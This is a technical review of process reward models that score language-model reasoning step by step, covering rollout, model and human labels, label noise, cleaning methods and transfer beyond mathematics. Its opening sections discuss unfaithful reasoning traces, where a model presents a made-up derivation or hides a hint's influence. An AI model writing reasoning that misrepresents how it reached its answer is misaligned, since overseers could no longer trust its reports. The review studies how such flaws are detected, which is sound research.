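
Better training can't remove this limit. Suppose ten models write the same trace and seven of them used its steps. A judge that reads only the text can do no better than give all ten a score of 0.7. It can still do better than chance if unfaithful traces tend to look different, but only by relying on that tendency, since it can't observe what the model did.

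Correctness is a poor substitute for faithfulness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer but present a made-up derivation, or give an accurate record of flawed reasoning.

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 traces from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, general facts and biology. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful.

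Shen and colleagues also compared two prompted judges, one that looked for errors in individual steps and one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole trace. The whole-trace judge agreed better with the experts in 14 of 16 comparisons, and its F1 score was about 8 points higher on average across all 16. On mathematics, the step judge did nearly as well, with an average gap of less than 3 points.

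These results don't show that either judge can detect how a model reached its answer. The experts couldn't observe this, so they relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps or an explanation that seemed to justify a conclusion already chosen. A judge can agree with them by recognising the same signs. Other methods test the model itself, for example by inserting a mistake into its trace and checking whether the answer changes. These methods generally agreed less with the experts, which could mean that the methods are poor or that the experts' labels miss what the methods detect. Mittal and Arike avoid the problem by using "faithfulness" to mean whether the written steps support the answer, which is visible in the trace.

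Another approach is to plant a known cause in the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, studied cases where such a cue had changed a model's answer, and counted a response as faithful if it acknowledged the cue's influence. When GPT-4o acted as a reward model, it preferred the unfaithful response in 63 per cent of comparisons for a Gemini reasoning model and 71 per cent for a Qwen one. Length may explain part of this, since the unfaithful response was also the shorter one in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons.

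GPT-4o's preference may be correct if the task is to judge the quality of an argument. "The hint said 18, so I'll answer 18" may be an honest account of how the model chose its answer, but it is a bad reason for that answer. A scorer trained to reward valid steps should score it low and tidy arithmetic high, even if the model invented the arithmetic after choosing its answer. In such cases, a scorer that judged validity better would more reliably score the unfaithful trace higher.

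## Which errors do scorers inherit from their training labels?

A scorer learns to predict its training labels, whether or not they are right. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, but the scorer learns mistakes that recur in the same kind of step. Rollouts, labelling models and people each produce different recurring mistakes.

### Rollout labels

The second step of the pencil trace wrongly gives 48 − 12 = 38. Rollout labelling judges this step by having a model, called the completer, continue from it eight times. Suppose five continuations divide 38 by 2 and answer 19, while three correct 38 to 36 and answer 18. The hard label is 1, because at least one continuation reached the correct answer, and the soft label is 3/8, but the right label is 0. Training on the hard label pushes the scorer to approve a false subtraction, while training on the soft label pushes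 it towards a middling score, which a correct step in a difficult problem might also get.

Rollouts can also mislabel correct steps as wrong. If the completer reaches the answer only 10 per cent of the time after a correct step in a hard problem, there is a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a 0. If the completer also repairs a wrong step 10 per cent of the time, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one continuation succeeds and that step gets a 1. Because the success rates are identical, no number of rollouts can separate the two steps. Using 32 continuations lowers the chance of mislabelling the correct step to 3 per cent but raises the chance of mislabelling the wrong one to 97 per cent.

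In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard rollout labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K. The rollout labels matched the human labels on 61.0 to 66.5 per cent of steps, where coin flips would match on half. Larger completers didn't reliably produce more matches. A 1.5B mathematics model reached 65.5 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for a general 32B model.

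The completer's strength affects which mistake is more common. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran four completers on the ProcessBench solutions and measured how often each one solved each problem from scratch. On problems that a completer rarely solved, its rollouts tended to place the first error too early, because it often failed to reach the right answer even from correct steps. A strong Qwen completer placed the first error too late mainly on problems it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake. Switching to a stronger completer therefore partly replaces false alarms with false passes.

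Scorers trained on these labels make both mistakes. In one example from Xie and colleagues, a scorer trained on uncleaned rollout labels gave 0.889 to a step in a trace about the prime factors of 10,101, even though the step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The same scorer gave 0.403 to a conversion from base 3 that they present as correct. But the printed step writes its last term as 1 and then adds 2, so the low score is less clearly a mistake than they suggest.

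Steps with a positive hard label but very few successful continuations may do the most harm. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that they act like wrong steps whose labels someone has flipped. Its analysis considers a simple scorer that already gives the right probability $q$ that a step is correct, and asks how strongly training would still push it around. If each label has a chance $\eta$ of being flipped, the average squared size of the push is proportional to

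$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

For a clear-cut step with $q=0.99$, this is about 0.01 when the labels are clean and 0.11 when 10 per cent are flipped. Steps that should barely affect the scorer then affect it about ten times as much, and nearly all of that effect is noise. The formula assumes the same flip rate for every step, but rollout mistakes depend on the problem and the completer.

### Labels from another model

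A labelling model reads the step itself, so a later step that happens to correct an error doesn't affect its label. But it approves errors that it fails to detect. If it wrongly classifies 481 as prime, it will approve that claim in every trace, and collecting more traces will only repeat the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label their training data, and its results as a prompted judge on ProcessBench give an idea of which errors it misses. Averaged over the four problem sets, it identified the faulty step in 46 per cent of flawed solutions and passed 93 per cent of sound ones. A 7B scorer trained on its labels identified the faulty step in 31 per cent and passed 97 per cent. Both models were lenient, and the scorer was more so, which may be partly because it is smaller.

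Lightman and colleagues used their large scorer to label data for smaller ones. It had the same tendency, leaning slightly towards "correct", so they marked a step as wrong whenever it gave "negative" a probability above 20 per cent. This threshold catches some errors that the large scorer rates as probably correct, but still misses those it rates as almost certainly correct.

Outside mathematics, a labelling model is often the only affordable source of step labels. Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label steps in their 14-subject experiments because expert annotation in fields such as law and medicine costs even more than in mathematics. To study traces that recover from an error, they used the human labels in ProcessBench, because results on the other subjects would have depended on the labelling model's reliability.

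### Human labels

People can judge a step directly, but their labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about three quarters of the labels, leaving out quality-control questions and steps that labellers couldn't finish. Before the main phase, each labeller marked 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers kept testing labellers afterwards and removed those whose work got worse. In an earlier and much smaller DeepMind project, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20 per cent of their data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left labels covering 530 problems.

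The high cost also keeps coverage narrow. Every solution in PRM800K answers a MATH problem, and nearly all come from one GPT-4-based generator trained to write one step per line. A scorer trained on these labels learns mostly from one model's mistakes in one format. The labellers also knew the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. This helped them resolve their own misunderstandings, but it meant they knew in advance that most traces contained an error, which may have made them more suspicious of odd but valid steps.

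Experts often disagree about where reasoning goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators mark 18 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0 per cent of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9 per cent on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step containing the error only 43.4 per cent of the time, or 64.3 per cent if choices one step apart counted as agreement. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then drops it.

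The pilot was small, but the same difficulty appeared in the main study. Physicists had time to label only 174 of the 237 solutions. In a separate procedure, two language models debated all 237. When both procedures found an error in a solution, they placed it at the same step 51.4 per cent of the time. The cases that matter most for a judge of reasoning are those where a right answer rests on flawed reasoning, and the lead author had to decide the label in 16 of these 24 cases.

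Disagreement about which step contains the first error affects training. If one expert places the error at step 4 and another at step 6, the first expert's labels mark step 4 as wrong and the second's mark it as correct. Step 5 is correct in the second expert's data and missing from the first's, because training stops at the first error.

### Comparing the three sources

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on each kind of label. The rollout labels and the model labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from about 264,000 PRM800K samples. The table gives each scorer's F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench and their average. It also gives the percentage of right answers when each scorer picked the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

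| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Another model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems, which the completers could nearly always solve, and worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on rollout labels passed only 41.3 per cent of sound solutions, compared with 97.1 per cent for the scorer trained on model labels. We'd expect this if the completers often failed after correct steps. But rollout labels don't always make a scorer reject so many sound solutions. When Zhang and colleagues trained a scorer on Math-Shepherd, another rollout-labelled dataset with about 440,000 samples, it passed 93.8 per cent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions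 but found the error in only 7.4 per cent of the flawed ones.

Human labels gave the best results on the three harder sets, even though all the labels were for MATH problems. Within mathematics, accurate labels therefore seem to matter more than wider coverage or more samples. The evidence for human labels is less direct than for the other two sources because PRM800K also uses different problems, and a different model wrote its solutions.

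The three rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 selection. Selection counts only final answers, and rollout labels record how often a completer reaches the right one. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer solutions from the model that wrote the candidates, and a substantial share contained flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A scorer that overlooks the flaws in such a solution gets credit for choosing it, while a scorer that marks it down may choose one with a wrong answer instead.

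Rollout labels may also have an advantage because the completers belong to the same Qwen family as the model that wrote the eight candidates, while PRM800K's solutions come from GPT-4. Even so, their lead over human labels is only one point, and it shrinks to about 0.4 points without Minerva Math, one of the seven benchmarks. None of the three scorers beat a majority vote, which got 66.2 per cent, and the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd came last on both tests. The selection results are therefore weak evidence in favour of rollout labels, whereas the differences in error-finding are large.

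### Keeping only labels that agree

Rollouts and labelling models tend to make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the two agreed, about 40 per cent of 860,000. On ProcessBench, a scorer trained on these solutions clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels. It roughly matched one trained on all the model labels, while using much less data. Best-of-8 results hardly changed.

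Zhang and colleagues then filtered three million rollout-labelled samples down to 1.5 million, and the 7B scorer they released reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. The labelling model scored 61.2 as a prompted judge, so a scorer can outperform its labeller. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. The team suggests that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels blur the line between right and wrong by giving many correct steps a value below 1.

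Keeping only the solutions that two sources label the same way removes more errors when the sources' mistakes are independent. Suppose each source gives the wrong yes-or-no label to 20 per cent of solutions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 per cent of solutions, and only about 6 per cent of those labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, the filter removes nothing and 20 per cent of the labels stay wrong. Skipped steps are a likely example of a shared mistake, because both sources may overlook them.

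Keeping only the traces on which two sources agree at every step also removes a larger share of long traces than of short ones. If the sources agree on each step of a sound trace with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, they agree on every step in 77 per cent of five-step traces but only 36 per cent of 20-step traces. The filter that Lee and colleagues applied to their generative process scorer's written checks removed long traces in this way.

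They measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much the trace lengths in one set would have to change, on average, to match those in another. The distance from the test set was 0.2 for the unfiltered multi-subject data and 3.1 after filtering. Across the 14 subjects, a larger distance went with a smaller gain over majority voting (correlation −0.625). This doesn't prove that the filter caused the poor results, because mistakes that accumulate over long traces could produce the same pattern. Having Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the labels let more checks pass the filter but didn't improve the results. In mathematics, where humans labeled the steps, filtering brought the lengths closer to the test set, so filtering for agreement doesn't always remove long traces.

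### Why so many scorers lean towards "correct"

Even accurate labels can make a scorer lenient if most of them are positive. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2 per cent of the solutions end correctly. The figures differ because one error is enough to spoil a solution. For example, if labelling stops at a wrong fourth step after three correct ones, 75 per cent of the labelled steps are correct, but the solution is not. In the short first phase, before the researchers began selecting solutions with wrong answers, 85.1 per cent of solutions ended correctly.

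With these proportions, a scorer that has no information about a step does best by scoring it 0.731. Suppose a step's wording is twice as likely to occur in a wrong step as in a correct one. If the training data had equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, the step would have a 33 per cent chance of being correct. With PRM800K's proportions, the chance is 58 per cent, so the step passes a threshold of 0.5. This prediction is sensible for similar data, but it is the wrong default for an auditor, for whom missing an error is worse than rechecking a sound step.

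Agrawal and colleagues argue that the usual loss function amplifies the leniency that this imbalance causes. PRM800K's proportions can't directly explain the leniency of Qwen's 7B scorer, because the scorer's builders trained it on their own data. But any training set of mostly correct steps could have a similar effect.

Their alternative, called PRISM, trains on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same problem from the same earlier steps, but one is right and the other is wrong. If the scorer gives them $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$, the loss is

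$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(r^{+}-r^{-}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 for the right step and 0.8 for the wrong one give a loss of 0.64. If the wrong step gets 0.2 instead, the loss is 0.40. Every pair contains one step of each kind, so the scorer can't reduce its loss by scoring everything highly.

PRM800K's labels provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues treated a later step from the same solution as a wrong continuation of the current point. In the pencil problem, "36 ÷ 2 = 18" would count as wrong immediately after "4 × 12 = 48", because the subtraction is missing. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. Training on these pairs might help a scorer catch the skipped steps that Qwen's scorer often missed in the tests by Sun, Yeo and colleagues, but it could also teach the scorer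 to reject steps that reasonably combine two operations.

Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones. The further the scorer already rates the right step above the wrong one, the easier the pair. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs in which the scorer prefers the wrong step, because they found these too difficult to learn from reliably. Some of these pairs are probably mislabeled, but others must be the false passes that the method is meant to remove.

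Starting from Qwen's 7B scorer, PRISM reduced the share of wrong PRMBench steps that passed from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent, but the share of correct steps it flagged rose from under 5 to 12.7 per cent. The new loss on a small set of pairs reduced the share of wrong steps that passed only to 61.1 per cent, and the old loss with the additional data only to 67.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from combining the new loss with the additional data.

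Correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones in PRMBench, so the trade is less favourable than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 steps, PRISM catches about 35 more wrong ones and raises about 68 more false alarms. The share of its flags that are correct falls from about 55 to 44 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues accept this because they mainly want scorers to select answers and train models, and they consider false passes more damaging for those uses. Anyone using a scorer to grade reasoning has to decide whether the same trade is worthwhile. They also report that PRISM balanced the two mistakes better across a range of thresholds, so the difference isn't only a matter of where the threshold is set.

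### Flipping labels on purpose

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. They varied both the share of traces affected and the chance of flipping each step within those traces. They then trained 1.5B and 7B scorers and tested whether these could distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The discriminative process scorers were very sensitive to the flips, while the generative ones were much less so.

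Scorers are sensitive to label errors partly because training on a trace stops at the first step marked wrong. If a sound trace has 10 steps and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, all ten labels are correct only 35 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the scorer learns that a correct step is wrong and is not trained on the steps after it.

Lee and colleagues explain the generative scorers' robustness by citing reports that random label noise can mildly discourage memorising the training data. The agreement filter offers a simpler explanation if it ran after the labels were flipped. A strong model rarely writes a check that matches a randomly flipped label, so the filter would discard most of the affected traces before training.

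Random flips are also easier to handle than most real labelling mistakes. If a labelling model misses the same kind of error every time, its written checks will match its labels, and the filter will keep them. The robustness that Lee and colleagues found in mathematics didn't extend to their multi-subject data, which a model had labelled. On that data, the generative process scorer did worst of the four types.

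### Cleaning rollout labels

Several groups have tried to correct the mistakes in rollout labels while keeping their low cost. Zhang and colleagues tested the most obvious fix, which is to require more than one successful rollout before labeling a step correct. As they gradually raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, results got worse on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection. A higher threshold rejects more wrong steps that the completer happened to repair, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems.

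Xie and colleagues use a language model to read the successful continuations and no longer count those that explicitly correct the step as successes. In the pencil example, this would remove all three successes and change the hard label from 1 to 0. A continuation that wrote 36 without mentioning the mistake might still count as a success.

They then train a scorer and compare its scores with the labels. Where the two differ by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and they train again. They argue that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so a large difference probably means the label is wrong. Their own check makes this doubtful, because agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5 to 69.3 per cent for the completer and judge they used to build the training data. With so many labels still disagreeing with the human ones, the procedure can also add the scorer's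 mistakes to the data.

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, relies on how often the completer solves each problem from scratch and uses no second model. It runs step-by-step rollouts only on wrong-answer solutions to problems the completer usually solves. Right-answer solutions to those problems go into the training data as fully correct. Because rollouts often place an error slightly too late, SCAN uses soft labels for the two steps before the apparent error and hard labels for earlier steps. It also divides each soft label by the completer's solve rate, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves the problem 75 per cent of the time, a success rate of 0.375 after a step becomes a label of 0.5.

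The table compares 7B scorers built on Qwen2.5-Math models. As before, the two accuracies are plain averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Training labels | Samples | Flawed traces (%) | Sound traces (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, uncleaned | 128,000 | 20 | 71 | 30.4 |
| Rollouts, without explicit repairs | 128,000 | 35 | 72 | 44.3 |
| The same, after repeated relabelling | 128,000 | 47 | 74 | 57.4 |
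| Rollouts, cleaned by SCAN | 197,000 | 53 | 66 | 59.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |
| Rollouts and a labelling model in agreement | 1,500,000 | 63 | 89 | 73.5 |

Scorers trained on cleaned rollouts now match those trained on human labels on F1, but they find more errors and reject far more sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN scorer passes 47.8 per cent of sound solutions, compared with 87.3 per cent for the scorer trained on human labels. Xie and colleagues designed their relabelling mainly to fix false alarms, but the pass rate for sound OlympiadBench solutions stayed at about 60 per cent after cleaning. Nearly all of the F1 gain on that benchmark came from catching more errors.

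This is probably because rollouts provide little information about correct steps when the completer can't solve the problem. SCAN avoids such problems, so its scorer is probably trained on few sound solutions to hard ones. A labelling model can label a correct step as correct without finishing the problem, which may be why agreement filtering does so much better on sound traces. The filtered dataset is also far larger, and nobody has compared these methods on the same solutions.

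Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, judge a step by how much it changes the completer's success rate. They divide the rate after the step by the rate from the question alone, and label the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the completer always solves the pencil problem from the question alone but succeeds only three times in eight after the false subtraction, the ratio is 0.375 and they label the step wrong. If the completer solves a harder problem only three times in eight from the question alone, a step that leaves the rate unchanged has a ratio of 1 and counts as correct. This method avoids the main fault of a fixed threshold, but it still labels a wrong step correct if the completer recovers from it often enough.

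Their dataset has only 50,000 step labels, about half of them for wrong steps. When a 1.5B scorer trained on it was used to choose among 128 solutions by Gemma2-2B, 38.0 per cent of the chosen answers were right, compared with 35.8 per cent for a scorer trained on PRM800K. This result is weak evidence of how well the scorer finds errors, because human labels produced worse scorers than rollouts did on best-of-N selection in the Qwen team's comparison.

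In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) generate new mistakes instead of cleaning old labels. One model rewrites correct steps from reference solutions to introduce errors, and the scorer is trained to detect them. The rewriting model earns a point for a wrong step that the scorer accepts, gets nothing for one that the scorer catches, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. As the scorer improves, the rewriting model has to produce subtler errors to earn points. Lightman and colleagues also looked for errors that fooled their scorer, but they needed people to find them.

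Here a program labels a rewritten step as right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference. Juneja and colleagues report that models solved an average of 3.4 percentage points more problems when guided by the resulting scorer than when guided by the strongest competing one. But the program can only measure how far a step departs from the reference. If it labels a valid alternative as wrong, the scorer will learn to reject correct reasoning that uses an unfamiliar approach.

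## Do scorers still tell good reasoning from bad on new subjects and new models?

Most process scorers were trained on solutions to mathematics problems. Anyone who uses one to grade a chemistry answer, a legal argument or the output of a newer model assumes that it still works there. The subject, the difficulty or wording of the questions, and the model that wrote the traces can all differ from the training data. Many tests change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a poor result.

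For harder mathematics, experts have marked the wrong steps, so researchers can test directly whether a scorer finds them. Few such marks exist for other subjects, so researchers mostly test whether a scorer helps to select right answers.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*VersaPRM* contains the broadest test of mathematics-trained scorers on other subjects. The test used about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and the scorers weighted a vote among 16 solutions per question. Each solution counted in proportion to its score, whereas an ordinary majority vote counts them all equally, so seven solutions with the same answer and an average score of 0.7 (4.9 in total) would beat nine with another answer and an average of 0.5 (4.5).

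The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary vote and the points each scorer added. The team describes the Qwen scorer used here as trained on PRM800K, so it is probably weaker than the two the Qwen team released in January 2025.

| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
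| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |

The scorers still helped in physics and chemistry, where many questions need mathematical reasoning, but added almost nothing in psychology, history, philosophy and biology. The test is too small to rank subjects precisely. With 150 questions, a gain of 0.34 points is half a question, and the 4.80-point gain in mathematics is only about seven.

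A gain near zero could also mean that the solutions left little room for improvement. That can't be the main reason in law, because a scorer that the same team trained on many subjects beat the majority vote there by 7.9 points. The paper's abstract gives the Qwen scorer's gain in law as 1.3 points instead of 0.35, so the abstract's comparison probably used a different number of solutions.

Scorers trained only on mathematics can struggle even on physics. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM, their generative scorer, with a discriminative scorer built on the same model. Both had trained only on mathematics, and the test was 86 doctoral-level physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With 32 solutions per question, ThinkPRM led to accuracy 8 points higher than the discriminative scorer, whose results dropped substantially when the pool grew to that size.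 The 8-point gap amounts to about seven questions. These questions are also harder than most in MMLU-Pro, so the change of subject may not be the only reason the discriminative scorer did worse.

### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained two scorers from the same 72B Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on programming, and had each choose among candidate programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

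| Model that wrote the programs | Majority vote | Mathematics scorer | Code scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics scorer did better than the code scorer in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in two. This may be due as much to the code scorer's weaker training labels as to transfer. The mathematics data included human labels, and the team kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code data, language models wrote and labelled the reasoning. A code scorer trained on equally good labels might have done better than the mathematics scorer.

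Chen and colleagues also looked for what the two kinds of task have in common. For each response, they computed how strongly every weight in a reference model affected the processing of that text:

$$A_i=\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight and $F$ is the reference model's output. The full list of these values works as a fingerprint of the response, and similar fingerprints suggest similar reasoning. The similarity between mathematics and code responses was 26.75 before selection, about 29 when scorers had selected the responses in only one set, and 30.95 when they had selected both. Chen and colleagues conclude that scorers prefer responses with similar underlying patterns, and they give an example in which text where the model rethinks an earlier step scores higher.

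We can't tell from this measurement whether the preference is a fault, because selected responses are also more often correct, and correct responses may resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Comparing the selected responses with correct responses chosen at random would show whether correctness alone explains the resemblance. If scorers do reward a familiar style of reasoning, they will transfer well only to subjects where good work looks like good mathematics.

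Trained scorers did worse in other tests on code. On 200 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ThinkPRM beat the discriminative scorer by 4.5 points, or nine problems. The 7B scorer from the Qwen team, which had far more training data, also did poorly. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that when trained scorers chose among programs for LeetCode problems, accuracy rose little or even fell as the number of candidates grew. It suggests this happened because many of the scorers had trained only on mathematics and because they split their input at line breaks, which may not divide a program into sensible steps.

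Pool size might explain why these findings differ. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol with eight samples per problem, whereas the tests with less favourable results used up to 32 or 64. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that gets a very high score. A mathematics-trained scorer could therefore be useful for choosing among a few programs but unreliable when it has to reject every bad program in a large pool.

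### Training on many subjects

Training on more subjects is the obvious remedy, but it requires step labels. The VersaPRM team had Llama-3.1-8B write 84,098 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions and used Llama-3.1-70B to look for the first bad step in each. According to Liu and colleagues, the dataset cost less than 100 dollars to produce. The team then checked 90 of the solutions by hand and agreed with 83 per cent of the "correct" labels and 70 per cent of the "flawed" ones, which suggests that about three quarters of the solutions have the right label.

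The labelling model also saw the correct answer and was instructed to count any contradiction of it as an error. When the team removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the solutions first labelled correct fell from 83 to 7 per cent. They didn't remove the two separately, so either could have caused the drop. But if removing the answer caused most of it, a scorer trained on these labels may have learned more about which answers are right than about which arguments are valid.

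Lee and colleagues used the same data to compare all four types of scorer (discriminative and generative, outcome and process). They trained each type from the same underlying models so that differences in the results would come from the scorer type.

The first tests, on mathematics, largely confirmed earlier work. The discriminative process scorer beat the discriminative outcome scorer, which did worse than a majority vote when used with a 1.5B model. The generative scorers selected answers better than the discriminative ones, and the generative outcome scorer did best by a small margin.

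Process scorers lost their advantage across 14 subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each scorer picked one of 16 traces. The last column gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16, which is the most any scorer could achieve.

| Model that wrote the traces | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process | Any right |
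|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome scorer did best for every writing model, beating the next best type by 2 to 5 points, and it did not fall notably behind the others in any subject. The two discriminative scorers were within a point of each other throughout. The generative process scorer came last for three of the writing models and second for the other two, including the strongest, so Lee and colleagues are a little harsh in describing it as uncompetitive. The four types ranked similarly when they repeated the experiment with two smaller underlying models, one from the Llama family and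 one from Qwen.

Lee and colleagues attribute the process scorers' poor results to long traces and noisy step labels. The effect of changing subject is hard to isolate because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, while a language model labelled those in the other subjects. In the mathematics experiments, the outcome scorers were also trained on whether every step was right, which is a better signal than whether the final answer was right.

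An additional experiment suggests that labels explain part of the change. When Gemini 2.0 Flash refined the step labels, accuracy with the discriminative process scorer rose from 65.6 to 66.6 per cent on the Llama-3.1-8B traces. That put it about one percentage point ahead of the discriminative outcome scorer but more than 3 points behind the generative one. Expert labels in every subject might restore more of the advantage, but nobody has collected them on this scale.

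These results concern right answers, so they don't establish that an outcome scorer is the better judge of an argument. The generative outcome scorer writes out a step-by-step check, and there is some evidence that outcome scorers use the steps. Lee and colleagues took traces with a wrong step but a right answer, and replaced everything before the final step with steps from other traces. Both kinds of outcome scorer then did much worse at recognising the right answers, so they were not just recalling the answer. The drop was larger for 7B models than for 1.5B ones. But an outcome scorer still gets full credit in this test for approving an unsound argument that ends in the right answer.

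Outside mathematics, a check can go wrong by misreading the facts, and legal reasoning depends heavily on reading them correctly. In a law example from the training data, a neighbour testifies that she has frequently observed a man over the years and that he always crosses the street outside the crosswalk. The solution treats this as evidence of habit. QwQ-32B's written check concludes that crossing "frequently" is probably regular enough to be a habit, but in the testimony "frequently" describes how often the neighbour saw him. The filter kept this check because its verdicts matched the step labels.

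Lee and colleagues then tested the scorers on three other exams without further training. The generative outcome scorer again did best on GPQA-Diamond. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (legal exam questions), both generative scorers clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative outcome scorer led on traces by SmolLM3 and roughly tied with the generative process scorer on traces by Gemma. The medical and legal results cover traces from only those two models, because the other models that wrote traces did worse than random guessing. The scorers had also trained on health and law questions from MMLU-Pro, so these results test them on new exams more than on new subjects.

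The best scorer, the generative outcome scorer, is also the slowest. In Lee and colleagues' setup, it took 0.057 seconds per trace, while the discriminative scorers took 0.0005. Scoring a million traces would take about 16 hours with the generative scorer and about eight minutes with a discriminative one.

### What training on a single subject costs

A hospital or law firm might prefer to train a scorer only on its own subject. To test this approach, Lee and colleagues trained each type of scorer on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time and compared it with the version trained on all 14. Both discriminative scorers lost a lot of accuracy, the outcome scorer slightly more than the process scorer. The generative scorers lost little and sometimes improved.

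Training on one subject also means training on much less data, so the experiment doesn't show that a scorer for law benefits from training on chemistry traces. The full set has 84,098 traces, while law has 7,806 and history only 1,275. Lee and colleagues favour data quantity as the explanation. A discriminative scorer has to learn its task from thousands of labels, whereas a generative one starts from a model that can already explain what is wrong with a solution. An experiment to separate quantity from variety would compare a scorer trained on the 7,806 law traces with one trained on 7,806 traces spread over all the subjects.

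### Harder and differently worded questions

ProcessBench directly tests how well scorers find errors on harder questions in the same subject. The table compares F1 scores on its easiest set, grade-school problems, with those on its hardest, Omni-MATH. The first two rows are 7B scorers that Jia and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data, one with rollout labels and one with their own method. The other rows come from *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*.

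| Judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 7B scorer, rollout labels | 59.2 | 8.1 |
| 7B scorer, Jia and colleagues' method | 65.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, whole solution at once | 79.5 | 69.4 |
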